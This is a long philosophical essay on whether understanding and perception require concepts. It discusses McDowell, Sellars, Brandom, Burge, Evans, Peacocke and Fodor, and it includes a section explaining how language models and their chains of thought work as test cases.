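# Does Understanding Require Concepts? Reasons, Representation and Artificial Systems

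## The claim and the terms in which it is disputed

Conceptualism, in the philosophy of perception, is the view that a rational person's experience already involves the concepts she uses to judge and reason. Its best-known defender is John McDowell of the University of Pittsburgh. Conceptualists often make the larger claim that only a subject who can reason, and can change her mind for a reason, has the world in view at all. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject this larger claim and hold that animals, parts of brains and some machines represent the world, correctly or incorrectly, without being able to reason about it.

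A man sees through his kitchen window that it is raining and goes to fetch the washing. If asked why, he will say that it is raining. If told that the neighbour's sprinkler is hitting his window, he may take that back. His dog has also run in from the garden, and a sensor in a passing car has detected drops on the windscreen and started the wipers. All three responded to the rain, but on the larger claim only the man has the rain in view, because only he can treat it as a fact that bears on other things and as something he might be wrong about.

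### From Kant to McDowell

The model for this claim comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), which traced knowledge to the senses and the understanding working together. The senses give us what Kant called intuitions of particular objects, and the understanding supplies concepts. He wrote that intuitions without concepts are blind. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave the idea its modern form in his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". He argued that when we call a state knowledge, we do not just describe it but also place it in the logical space of reasons, which he explained as the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says".

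The space of reasons is a metaphor for relations of justification. That it is raining supports the claim that the washing will get wet, and counts against the claim that the sky is clear. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell (2018) takes the metaphor to cover more than knowledge. It also applies to someone who merely thinks of a celestial city, or to whom something looks red, because we make sense of such states by asking how they fit with the person's other reasons and beliefs. We make sense of a falling stone as an instance of how stones regularly behave. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell wrote as if reasons and natural laws were the only two ways of making sense of things. He has since withdrawn that view and grants that much animal behaviour fits the model of natural law poorly.

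*Mind and World* starts from a worry about how thought can be about the world. It seems that thinking must be answerable to experience, or it would be idle. But if an experience is only a natural event, such as light striking a retina, it seems able to cause a belief but not to give a reason for it. (Sellars called the contrary idea, that bare sensory input justifies beliefs, the Myth of the Given.) McDowell responds that experience has conceptual content from the start.

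In a lecture printed in *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek 2000), McDowell explains conceptual capacities through judgement, the act of making up one's mind about how things are. A woman who judges that there is a red cube in front of her uses her abilities to think of things as red and as cubes, and combines them much as a sentence combines words. She is responsible for the result, and anyone may ask her why she thinks so. When she simply sees the red cube, the same abilities come into play in the same combination, but without her doing anything, since how things look is not up to her. McDowell therefore says that judging exercises conceptual capacities while seeing only "actualises" them. Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter, replying to McDowell in the same volume, compares this to a film hero so thoroughly drilled in martial arts that he uses his training automatically when he sees a villain.

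Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, draws attention to a passage of *Mind and World* in which McDowell ties the word "conceptual" to a network of abilities for adjusting one's thinking to experience. A capacity that an outside stimulus could trigger, but that its owner could never use in making up or changing her mind, would not qualify, however reliable it was. This condition excludes a rain sensor. McDowell also excludes newborn children, because he thinks we acquire conceptual capacities in learning a language. In his view, human beings "are born mere animals" (quoted in Bakhurst 2015, *Training, Transformation and Education*) and become thinkers later.

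### Responding to a reason as such

McDowell accepts that when an animal sees a predator and runs, the predator is a reason to run and the running makes sense in light of it. He even accepts that the animal is in some sense justified in taking itself to be in danger. But he thinks the animal does not respond to the danger *as* a reason. To do that, it would have to be able to step back from its inclination to run and ask whether it should have that inclination.

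A pedestrian with a van bearing down on her can do this if she has a second to spare. She might notice that the van is braking and stay where she is, or decide that the danger is real but stay because there is a child in the road. Either way, it is now up to her whether to act on her inclination to move, and McDowell calls this a dimension of freedom. He attributes it to language, because someone who can say how things are can consider what a circumstance is a reason for without immediately acting on it. To respond to a reason as such, then, is to be able to ask whether a consideration supports what it inclines one to do or think, and to act on the answer.

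The word "able" is important in that definition. Nobody deliberates before jumping out of the way of a bus, and McDowell's account would be implausible if it required them to. Nagase reads him as requiring reflection in how a person acquires and maintains her abilities, where she can criticise and improve them, and not each time she uses one. On this reading, a chess master who sees the right move at a glance is still responding to reasons, since she can go back over the position and find out why another move would have been worse.

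McDowell admits that the dispute is partly verbal. Some people prefer to say that an animal's intelligent flight shows that it has the concept of danger. He thinks they are choosing to use a technical term differently, not disagreeing with him about the animal. But he insists that fleeing is different from being able to ask whether to flee, whatever one calls the difference.

### Three theses

The word "conceptualism" tends to bring three theses with it, and people often move from one to another without noticing.

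- The thesis about experience: a rational subject's perceptual experience involves her conceptual capacities.
- The thesis about the world: only a subject with conceptual capacities has the world in view.
- The thesis about understanding: only a subject with conceptual capacities understands anything.

The thesis about experience concerns only rational subjects. A literate adult can hardly look at a shop sign in her own language without reading it, so her literacy is involved in how the sign looks to her. Her two-year-old may still see the sign and understand that this is where the sweets come from. Similarly, the man's view of the rain may be entirely conceptual while his dog sees the same rain by other means and understands that the house is dry. These descriptions are consistent, so the thesis about experience can be true while the other two are false.

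Crary (2012) makes a related point in *Dogs and Concepts*. She argues that both supporters and opponents of conceptualism wrongly assume that a conceptualist must deny that animals have minds. Her example is the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who went directly from a conceptualist account of human awareness to comparing animal awareness with the workings of computers and record changers. This inference needs the further premise that the human way of being aware of things is the only way, which the conceptualist thesis about experience does not supply.

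The thesis about the world is harder to assess because it depends on what "world" means. McDowell sometimes distinguishes the environment in which an animal lives from the world towards which a rational being is oriented, a distinction Crary traces to Hans-Georg Gadamer. If the world is everything that one could state and call into question, then only a speaker has it in view, and the thesis is true more or less by definition. If having the world in view only means being aware of things around one, McDowell grants that to animals and sees no need to deny that their awareness is knowledge. The version worth disputing is the intermediate claim that a creature without conceptual capacities has no states at all that are about objective things and could be mistaken about them.

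McDowell's discussion of Sellars does not assert the thesis about understanding, which would fit poorly with what he grants to animals. One can also accept the thesis about the world and reject this one. A trained dog rolls over on command, and it is natural to say that the dog understands the command, whatever one thinks it has in view. Applied strictly, the thesis about understanding would also mean that a child understands nothing until it begins to speak, which few people would accept. Yet someone who argues that a machine understands nothing *because* it cannot respond to reasons as such is relying on this thesis.

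### Representation without reasons

The opposing theories explain representation first and reasoning later. A representation is a state with content, one that can be correct or incorrect about something. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, naturalistic theories have converged on two conditions: the state must reliably carry information about some feature of the environment, and the system must use that information in what it does. These conditions alone do not explain error. If squashed insects also start the wipers, the conditions allow us to say that the sensor detects rain-or-insects and is never wrong. The usual reply appeals to function. Designers built the sensor to detect rain, so its response to an insect is an error. In organisms, natural selection or learning determines the function. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind add that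 a state is a belief or a perception because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, whatever the system is made of. None of these accounts requires that the system be able to ask whether it has a good reason.

### Language models and chains of thought

Language models have given the dispute a new kind of test case, since they produce what look like reasons in great quantity. A language model is an artificial neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. During training an optimisation algorithm adjusts them, example after example, so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each possible successor:

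P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "It was pouring, so she took her", a good model gives "umbrella" a high probability and "piano" a very low one. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This error is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 2.3 for one tenth. Training reduces the average error.

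The dominant design is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's vector with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the model has to connect "it" with "class". Researchers can read and alter the values inside the network, called activations, while the model runs. This lets them test what information the activations carry and whether the output depends on it.

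To produce text, a program picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The choice often involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The weights do not change during an ordinary chat. If a user objects to an answer, the objection becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next tokens.

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they train a model to predict tokens in text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on sample prompts with suitable responses, and then use people's rankings of rival responses to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of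 inferring that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else. They are right, since a training objective does not describe everything the trained system does. But the fact that a model might have acquired some further ability is no evidence that it has.

A reasoning model is a language model that has gone through an extra stage of post-training, in which it learns to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The steps are made of ordinary tokens, and each token goes back into the network as input for what follows, so the model can solve problems that need more successive steps than one pass through the network can handle. Reasoning models consistently do better than ordinary ones on reasoning tasks.

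A model's chain of thought may not state the reasons for which it gave its answer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments by Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues in which the logical validity of the written steps was surprisingly weakly related to whether the final answer was correct. Some models did better after training on steps that were invalid or nonsensical. The steps may still contribute to the answer in some models, but a sensible-looking chain of thought cannot settle whether a model responds to reasons.

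### Four questions

Four questions help to locate a person, an animal or a machine in this dispute.

The rain sensor *carries information about the world* because its state varies with the water on the glass, and a puddle carries information in the same sense.

*Can it be wrong about the world?* The puddle fails this test, but the sensor passes if its designers' purposes are enough to give it a function, and many theories of representation require nothing more.

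*Does it revise on evidence?* The man who hears about the sprinkler gives up his belief, although the window looks as wet as before, because the news has removed the support that the wet window seemed to give. A sensor that switches the wipers off when the glass dries has not revised anything, because its state only followed the water.

*Does it treat reasons as reasons?* This is McDowell's question, and a similar one arises in work on inference. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to justify it. Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find such conditions over-intellectualised because they exclude unconscious reasoning and animal reasoning. Nagase keeps the question but relaxes the standard. He counts a capacity as systematically rational if the subject can improve it by exploiting the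 connections among the features of a situation, and he argues that this comes in degrees and is not unique to humans. If so, some creatures may treat reasons as reasons to some extent.

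## A shop assistant who sees that a tie is green, and a parrot that says "red"

Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, tells a story about John, a young man who sells neckties. John learned his colour words in the usual way, except that he has only ever looked at things in normal light. Every evening before closing he goes through his stock saying "This is red" and "That is green", and anyone there nods. Then someone invents electric lighting. John is the last in the neighbourhood to install it, and shortly afterwards his neighbour Jim comes in to buy a tie. John offers him one that he says is green. Jim says that it isn't green and takes John outside, where they can see that it is blue.

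John first defends his claim by saying that the tie was green indoors and is blue now. Jim reminds him that ties don't change colour when they are carried from one place to another. John suggests that perhaps electricity changes the colour and daylight changes it back, but Jim thinks that would be a queer kind of change. John then insists that they both *saw* that it was green in there, and Jim answers that they didn't, since nobody can see what isn't so. We couldn't tell from John's evening rounds whether he treats reasons as reasons, but we can tell from this argument, because he looks for ways to save his claim and drops each one when Jim gives him a reason to.

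The next time someone asks about the tie indoors, John stifles the urge to say "green" and says "blue". Sellars notes that John is drawing a conclusion from what he learned last time, not reporting what he sees. Later he has a better answer: "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

### Why "is green" comes before "looks green"

Sellars thinks many empiricists had the order backwards when they hoped to build up our knowledge of things like ties from reports of how they look. Such reports seem safer because John can be wrong about the colour of a tie but can hardly be wrong about how it looks to him. If we say that John sees that the tie is green, we credit him with the claim that it is green, and we endorse that claim. If we say that the tie looks green to him, we credit him with the same claim but withhold our endorsement. Nobody can withhold endorsement from a claim they don't understand,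 so John could not have learned what it is for something to look green before he knew what it is for something to be green.

A tie at the far end of a room can look red without looking scarlet, crimson or any other particular red, which supports this account. Claims are often unspecific in the same way. One can believe that Cleopatra's Needle is tall without believing that it is any particular number of feet tall. If looking red were simply a natural fact about the tie and the viewer, the lack of a particular shade would be strange, since every red thing has one.

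Sellars then argues that having the concept of green takes more than saying "This is green" when something green is there and the light happens to be good. The speaker must also know that the light is right for telling colours, and that requires other concepts, such as those of daylight and lamps. This looks circular, because nobody can find out about lighting without first noticing features of things. Sellars replies that a child picks up habits of response one at a time, but has none of these concepts until she has a whole battery of them.

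His own story doesn't fit this requirement well. Before the lamps arrive, John knows little about light and colour beyond, presumably, that he can't sort ties in the dark. If having the concept of green means knowing which conditions are standard, it isn't obvious that he has it the day before Jim's visit, and it would be odd to conclude that he acquired it by making a mistake. A more sensible reading is that this knowledge comes in degrees, and that John had enough to argue with Jim and has more now.

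### What the parrot lacks

Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, starts with a simpler case, a lump of iron. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a thin sense it sorts its surroundings into kinds. Brandom calls this a reliable differential response. If responding this way were enough for thinking, practically everything would think. A thermostat that turns on the heating when the temperature drops to 20 degrees also responds reliably, as does a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things.

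Brandom illustrates what is missing with an imaginary wand that lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". By trying it out, you learn that doorknobs and cats are grivey and that window shades and dogs are not. You can now apply the word without mistakes, but you don't know what you are saying about a cat when you call it grivey, because nothing follows from it. Or suppose you are clearing an attic where every box has a red, yellow or green sticker. All you can tell from the stickers is that boxes with the same colour have something in common. Once you learn that red means "throw away" and green means "keep", those stickers describe their boxes.

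This is the basic idea of inferentialism, the theory that a claim gets its content from what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. The parrot does not know that red things are coloured or that something red all over can't be green, so on this theory it has not said that anything is red. The theory also explains how two claims can differ in content even when the same situations justify both. Brandom is entitled to say "I will write a book about Hegel" exactly when he is entitled to say "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". But only the first implies that lightning won't strike him before he writes it.

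The point applies to people too. In *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, Brandom (1995) describes a twenty-month-old child who toddles into the living room and clearly says, "The house is on fire." If his seven-year-old sister made the same sounds, she would be warning the family to get out. She knows what would be evidence for her claim and what the family should do if it is true. The toddler knows neither, so Brandom argues that he has not claimed anything.

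Brandom denies that a response becomes a description because the creature learned it or because it picks out a complex combination of features. He doesn't mind if others use the word "concept" for mere labels, as long as they don't then treat the labels as descriptions.

But the trainer could also teach the parrot to squawk "That's coloured" after "That's red", and to fall silent if someone says "That's green". The parrot would then make the right transitions between sentences, yet this should not persuade anyone who doubted that it understood "red", since the trainer would only have given it more habits. Brandom therefore needs to distinguish drawing an inference from producing one trained response after another. He does so by appealing to social practice, in which people hold a speaker to the commitments she takes on by speaking. Much of what inferentialism seemed to explain then depends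 on an account of what it is to hold someone to a commitment.

The parrot example also supports only limited conclusions. Brandom invented a bird with one trick, and real parrots can do more. Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex could answer "colour" or "shape" when she asked what two objects had in common. Brandom's example is a good reason not to say that his parrot *understands* what it squawks, but it leaves open whether the parrot's vision *represents* what it sees. The parrot may still see a red berry, find its way to it, and sometimes mistake a painted bead for one. On a theory that ties representation to biological function, its vision does represent the berry, and nothing about the squawk counts against that. The rusting iron has no function that it could fail to perform, so it represents nothing. The thermostat might represent the temperature, if its designers' purposes count, but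 it understands nothing about heat.

### The Myth of the Given

Sellars thinks that knowing something by looking takes more than a grasp of concepts. His reasons come from an old problem about justification. If John believes one thing because he believes another, we can ask what supports the second belief, and these questions have to stop somewhere. Empiricists wanted them to stop at observations. As Sellars describes their view, there is a layer of facts that we know without inferring them, that settle all disputes about the world, and that we could know without knowing anything else. He calls this a form of the Myth of the Given.

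Mitani, in *Locating the Space of Reasons*, points out that Sellars rejects only the last part. Sellars agrees that when John looks at a tie in daylight, he doesn't infer that it is green, and that looking is how we settle such questions in the end. But he denies that John could know this one fact and nothing else. McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars’s essay called “Empiricism and the philosophy of mind”?*, accordingly stresses that Sellars's stated target is traditional empiricism, not empiricism in general.

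Sellars sets two conditions for a remark such as "This is green" to express observational knowledge. First, the speaker must be reliable, so that other people can infer from her remark that something green is there. Second, she must know that she is reliable. A well-trained parrot could satisfy the first condition, but Sellars calls the second decisive.

The second condition seems to lead to a regress. John can only know that his colour reports are reliable if he has observed many of them turning out right, and each of those observations would have needed the same knowledge beforehand. Sellars answers that John now remembers having said "green" when green things were there, and that he can know this now without having known it at the time, when he was only forming habits. The answer is ingenious, but few adults could recall such episodes from their childhood. McDowell thinks that Sellars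 didn't need it, because confidence in one's ability to tell colours doesn't have to rest on a record of past successes. That avoids the regress but leaves open what entitles John to the confidence.

Sellars argues that observation and general knowledge can depend on each other without leaving both unsupported, because they depend on each other in different ways. John infers that the shop has sold out of green ties from what he saw in the drawers. What he saw there also depends on his knowledge of lighting, but he didn't infer it from that knowledge. McDowell illustrates this second kind of dependence with the remark "This is a good light for telling the colours of things by looking". If a customer doubted John, the remark would help to show that he is entitled to call a tie green, because it supports his claim to be able to *see* what colour the tie is. But it can hardly be his evidence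 that the tie is green, since it would be equally true if the tie were blue.

### McDowell's argument that experience is conceptual

McDowell's central argument in *Mind and World* applies Sellars's rejection of the Given to a different problem. Sellars's two conditions concern knowledge, but McDowell, in a passage Mitani quotes, treats worries about knowledge as a symptom of a "deeper anxiety" about how our minds can be in touch with the world at all, which they must be even to get it wrong. The argument runs as follows.

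1. A person's thoughts are about the world only if they are answerable to it, which for thoughts about things like ties means answerable to experience.
2. Thoughts are answerable to experience only if experience can give the thinker reasons for and against them.
3. A bare causal impact on the senses cannot give anyone a reason.
4. Experience can give the thinker a reason only if its content is of a kind she can also judge to be so, and such content involves her conceptual capacities.

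It follows that if we have thoughts about the world, as we obviously do, our experience already draws on conceptual capacities.

McDowell supports the claim about causal impacts with a comparison. If a tornado drops a woman in a place she has been banished from, nobody can blame her for being there, but she still has no justification for being there. Likewise, if light from the tie merely causes John to believe it is green, we may excuse him for believing this, but he has no reason to think it true. A traditional empiricist would say that the bare sensation does justify the belief. McDowell's comparison is hard to answer if justifying a belief means giving John a reason he can base it on, but much less convincing if it only means making the belief a good one for him to have.

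The philosopher Donald Davidson agreed that causal impacts can't justify beliefs, and concluded that sensory experience justifies nothing. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983) he argued that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. The tie causes John's belief that it is green, but only that belief's fit with his other beliefs can justify it. The obvious worry about this coherentism is that a person's beliefs might fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world. Davidson answered by considering how a stranger would work out what John means. She would have to notice what prompts his remarks and assume that he is mostly right. If he says a certain word whenever it rains, she takes it to mean rain. In the simplest cases, then, John's beliefs are about whatever usually causes them, so most of them must be true.

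McDowell thinks that this reduces thought to a "frictionless spinning in a void". Davidson's stranger assumes that John's remarks mean something, and McDowell asks how they could if experience never gives John a reason to make them. But Davidson can reply that causal links to the rain, together with John's other beliefs, help give the remarks their meaning. McDowell's objection defeats that reply only if causal contact can't help give thoughts their content, which is what the two disagree about.

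Christopher Peacocke and other defenders of nonconceptual content deny a different premise. They say that an experience can give John a reason even if he lacks the concepts to state its content, as when he sees a shade he has no name for. Supporters of teleosemantics reject the starting point, because they think a bird's perceptual state is right or wrong about a berry in virtue of its biological function, whether or not the bird could ever weigh evidence about berries. McDowell himself changed one detail of his view in "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008). He no longer holds that an experience already contains a complete claim, such as that this tie is green, but says that it presents the tie to John in a way that puts him in a position to make the claim.

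Even if the argument is sound, it establishes only the thesis about the experience of rational subjects and leaves open whether the parrot represents the berry.

### Whether someone else can know it for me

Like McDowell, Brandom admires Sellars, but he thinks the second condition on observational knowledge is a mistake. He holds that a person can be justified in a belief without being able to justify it. If you reliably notice lighted candles in dark rooms, you are entitled to say that there is a candle in front of you, even if you couldn't cite your reliability. Someone has to be able to cite it, but that can be the person who credits you with knowledge. She reasons that since you came to believe by looking that there is a candle there, there probably is one.

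Brandom's best-known example, which Mitani retells, is a man who sorts chicks by sex for a living. He is very good at it but can't say how he does it. He believes he goes by sight, but research has shown that he goes by smell. Unlike a photocell, he understands what it means to call a chick female and can reason from it. Brandom thinks the man knows which chicks are female.

As it stands, the example does not refute Sellars. His condition was that the speaker should know *that* he is reliable, and a man who has kept this job for years surely knows that, however wrong he is about his method. It would be a counterexample only if he had no idea whether he was reliable. But then he would resemble Norman, a fictional clairvoyant from the work of the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. He has no evidence for or against the belief or his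 clairvoyance, but the power is real and the belief is true. Many people feel that Norman does not know where the President is. It doesn't help to add that a scientist has secretly tested him and found him reliable, because the test gives the scientist, not Norman, an excellent reason to believe that the President is in New York.

Brandom worries that the second condition would turn seeing into a kind of inference. John would have to notice that he felt like saying "green", remind himself that he is usually right, and conclude that the tie is green. McDowell agrees that this would not be observation, but he says Brandom faces the problem only because Brandom assumes that one thing can support another only as a premise supports a conclusion. John can say at the time "I can tell a green thing when I see one" without having inferred the tie's colour from it. That seems right, and it removes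 Brandom's main reason for dropping the condition.

This disagreement rests on another, about whether justification can rule out error. Brandom describes someone in a darkened room who seems to see a candle ten feet away, when there is a mirror five feet away and no candle behind it. Her belief is justified and false. Brandom concludes that justification never rules out error, so when we say someone *knows*, we credit her with a justified belief and add our own endorsement of it. McDowell replies that the woman in front of the mirror doesn't see that there is a candle there, and that a woman who does see this has a reason she could not have if there were no candle. Jim said much the same to John in the shop. The obvious objection is that neither woman can tell which situation she is in, and McDowell has to maintain that one of them can still have a better reason than the other.

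### Entitlement without a reason

Externalists about knowledge hold that what makes a true belief knowledge can be something the believer is unaware of. In the simplest version, which Alvin Goldman developed, a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. McDowell has complained that such a view leaves no principled reason not to count thermometers as knowers. But an externalist can answer, as Brandom's own account suggests, that a thermometer has no beliefs and therefore no knowledge. So the parrot and the thermostat are no objection to externalism about knowledge, and are a problem only for someone who thinks that a reliable response is already a belief.

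Tyler Burge gives a more careful version in "Perceptual Entitlement" (2003), which distinguishes two ways a belief can be warranted. A person has a *justification* if she has a reason for the belief that is available to her. She has an *entitlement* if the belief comes in the right way from a perceptual system that is reliable in its normal environment, even if she doesn't know or understand that this is so. Burge holds that perceptual states represent things correctly or incorrectly without involving concepts, and that they are not reasons. So he rejects McDowell's assumption that experience can affect whether a belief is warranted only by giving the thinker a reason. He can say that John was entitled to call the tie green on the evening of Jim's visit, although he was wrong, because his eyes were working normally and nothing had yet made him doubt them.

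This gives Burge a simple account of young children and animals, and he accuses Sellars and McDowell of demanding too much of perceivers. McDowell's lecture *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge* (2011) is partly a reply to him. McDowell accepts that something like entitlement may be the right account of creatures that can't reason, but he thinks a rational adult is better off because she can say how she knows. She doesn't need a theory of perception to do this. If someone asks John how he knows that the tie is green, it is enough for him to say "I can see it". McDowell also accuses Burge of a mistake about fallibility. John's ability to tell colours is fallible, but it doesn't follow that when he gets the colour right in good light, his grounds would be the same if the tie were blue.

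Once Jim has taken John outside, the two philosophers give John the same advice. He has learned of a defeater, that electric light changes how ties look, and he can't go on trusting his first impression in the shop until he has dealt with it. The philosophers disagree about people whom nobody has challenged, and about those too young to answer a challenge. A four-year-old who spots her ball under the sofa can say that she sees it, and McDowell would accept that as a reason. An eighteen-month-old can't say this, but she crawls straight to the ball, and it would be strange to deny that she knows where it is. McDowell doesn't have to deny it, since he lets animals have knowledge too. But then perception can give a child knowledge of the things around her before she has any reasons, and with language she gains the ability to defend and correct that knowledge.

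## A shade without a name and two lines that look unequal

A woman choosing paint compares two green sample cards and sees that they are different shades, though she has no name for either. McDowell holds that the abilities she uses in judging are already at work in how the cards look to her, so on his view she must have concepts that capture what she sees. The concept of green isn't enough, because both cards are green and they look different.

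The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans raised this problem in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Balog (2009), in *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content*, credits him with bringing the term "nonconceptual content" into the debate. On Evans's view, seeing a hungry cat and thinking that the cat is hungry both represent the cat, but only the thought consists of concepts. He doubted that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. If he was right, the woman can tell apart more shades than she has concepts for, so the content of her experience can't consist entirely of concepts she has. Philosophers call this the argument from fineness of grain.

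Christopher Peacocke, who developed the argument at Oxford, also proposed a way to say what such an experience represents. A theorist specifies, for every direction and distance from the woman's eyes, whether there is a surface there and, if so, its colour, texture and slope. Her experience is correct if the space around her is filled in that way, allowing for the limits of her eyesight. The theorist needs concepts of angles and hues to write the specification, but the woman can see the room without them.

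Abath points out in *Nonconceptual Content and Recognitional Capacities* that defenders of nonconceptual content usually claim both that we *lack* the concepts to specify how the world looks to us and that we don't *need* them for it to look that way. A paint chemist who had memorised a name for every visible shade would be a counterexample only to the first claim, since she presumably saw the shades before she learned the names.

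### "That shade"

McDowell replied in *Mind and World* that Evans had considered only the concepts we express with words like "chartreuse", and had forgotten that the woman can look at a card and think "that shade". This is a demonstrative concept, which picks out its object through the thinker's perception of it. It is exactly as fine-grained as her eyesight, because the card supplies the detail.

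But McDowell requires that "that shade", to count as a concept, express an ability that lasts at least a little longer than the experience. He describes someone who remembers the colour of a rose she can no longer see and thinks that she would like her walls painted that shade. She has the shade itself in mind, not just the description "the colour of the rose I saw on Tuesday". The condition goes back to Wittgenstein's joke about a man who says "I know how tall I am" and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. He can't be wrong, because he hasn't said anything about his height. If the woman could think "that shade" only while looking at the card, her thought that the card is that shade would be equally empty.

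Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, uses this condition against McDowell. He imagines someone who looks at two similar greens together and always says, correctly, that they differ. An examiner then shows her one of them ten times and asks each time whether it is the one that was on the left. She says yes five times and no five times. By McDowell's own test she has no concept of that shade, yet she plainly saw that it differed from the other one. Kelly thinks something like this is common. For example, anyone who has dropped two paint samples just after deciding which was better may have trouble saying which one it was.

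McDowell could say that her ability did outlast the experience, but only by a second. Kelly answers that, however short the interval, we can imagine someone whose memory for colours is too poor to bridge it. This matters because McDowell argued that experience *must* be conceptual if thought is to be about the world at all, and it would be odd if that depended on how well people happen to remember colours.

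Another reply is that she has a single experience of the difference between the cards, rather than an experience of each shade. She could then think of the cards as differing "in that way" without having a concept of either shade. Kelly admits he isn't sure how to rule this out. He suspects the difficulty would return, because differences between shades are also specific and people may fail to recognise them again.

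I think the conceptualist does better to drop the memory condition, which is what *Demonstrative Concepts Without Re-Identification* proposes.

While the woman is looking at the cards, she can reason about what she sees. She can think that this shade is darker than the curtains and would make the room gloomy, then change her mind when someone opens the blinds. The man with his hand on his head cannot do this. Kelly finds McDowell's reason for the condition weak but accepts the condition for a different reason. If a man looked at the same triangle ten times and could only guess whether it was the shape he had just seen on his left, Kelly would deny that he knew which shape "that shape" was.

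Peacocke objected to the word "shade". A small child can see the card without having the general concept of a shade, so that concept can't be part of how it looks to her. According to *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* (Bermúdez and Cahen, 2015), McDowell responded in 1998 by changing "that shade" to "coloured thus". This requires only the concept of being coloured, but some perceivers lack even that concept.

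A more serious objection is that the experience has to come before the concept. The natural explanation of why the woman can think "that shade" now, when she couldn't this morning, is that she has seen it. But if she needed the concept in order to see the shade, that explanation is circular. McDowell says that the ability "sets in with experience", so he can reply that she gets both together. He would then have to explain how light reaching her eyes gives her a concept of precisely that shade without her first seeing it. Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, defends McDowell and thinks his critics have underestimated him, but concedes that most philosophers find the appeal to demonstrative concepts inadequate.

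### Two lines of the same length

The Müller-Lyer illusion, named after the German psychiatrist who published it in 1889, consists of two parallel lines of equal length. One has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, and the other has reversed arrowheads, with fins that spread away from the line. The line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer, and the two lines look just as unequal after someone has measured them.

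This is a problem for anyone who thinks that perceiving something just is coming to believe it, a view the Australian philosopher David Armstrong defended in the 1960s. The person with the ruler would have to believe both that the lines are equal and that they aren't. But she isn't undecided, and would bet that they're equal. Armstrong could say that she is only inclined to believe they're unequal, and that what she knows stops her from believing it. But an inclination to believe something isn't yet a belief.

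McDowell can accept all this. He distinguishes having an experience from making a judgement, and in *Mind and World* he gives the example of someone who sees the Müller-Lyer lines but declines to judge that they are as they look. His view requires only that she *could* judge what the experience presents, that one line is longer. Likewise, the sentence "One line is longer" keeps its meaning when everyone knows that it is false. So although the persistence of the illusion is good evidence that experience isn't belief, it does little to show that experience lacks conceptual content.

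The illusion is still awkward for a conceptualist. McDowell explains conceptual capacities as ones we can use in adjusting our thinking, yet the lines go on looking unequal whatever the viewer learns. McDowell can reply that she uses the same grasp of length in her judgement, which she does adjust. But that grasp doesn't seem to do much to produce the illusion. When Irene Pepperberg showed Alex, a grey parrot, a version of the illusion with lines of different colours and asked which was bigger, he named the one that looks longer to us far more often than the other.

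The philosopher Tim Crane used a different illusion to argue for nonconceptual content. If you watch a waterfall for a minute and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards and yet to stay where they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, Crane argued that the content of this experience is contradictory, and that conceptual content can't be. D. H. Mellor and others disputed this. Crane's second premise may be false, since the sentence "The rocks are moving and not moving" is contradictory but uses ordinary concepts. Nobody can easily believe that sentence, so the waterfall illusion too may be better evidence about belief than about concepts.

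### Fodor's photographs

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for nonconceptual content in another way. He was best known for the theory that we think in a language of thought, a system of sentence-like representations in the brain whose words are concepts. In "Revenge of the Given" (2007), he claimed that some perceptual representations are more like pictures. They follow what he called the picture principle, that each part of a picture depicts part of the scene.

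Balog illustrates the principle with Leonardo's *Last Supper*. Wherever you cut the painting, each piece shows part of the scene, such as part of an apostle or of the table. The sentence "Judas is an apostle", by contrast, divides into a name and a predicate, and a piece such as "s an ap" contributes nothing to the meaning. Fodor therefore says that sentences have a *canonical decomposition*, one correct division into meaningful parts, and that pictures have none.

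He connects this with concepts through a photograph of three giraffes in the veldt. The same photograph also shows a family of giraffes and an odd number of Granny's favourite creatures. The words "three giraffes" specify one way of dividing up and counting what is there, and using them with understanding requires the concepts of three and of a giraffe. Taking the photograph requires only a camera and film. If perception contains pictures of this kind, they represent a scene without concepts for the things in it.

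To find out whether the mind uses pictures, Fodor checks for what psychologists call an item effect, which occurs when a process takes longer as the number of items grows. Suppose you want to know whether anyone in a philosophy department has red hair. With a written list, the search generally takes longer the more people are on it. With a group photograph, you can lay a filter over it that lets through only reddish light, and you get the answer equally fast for five philosophers or twenty-five. Fodor therefore counts the absence of an item effect as evidence, though not proof, that a mental process uses pictures.

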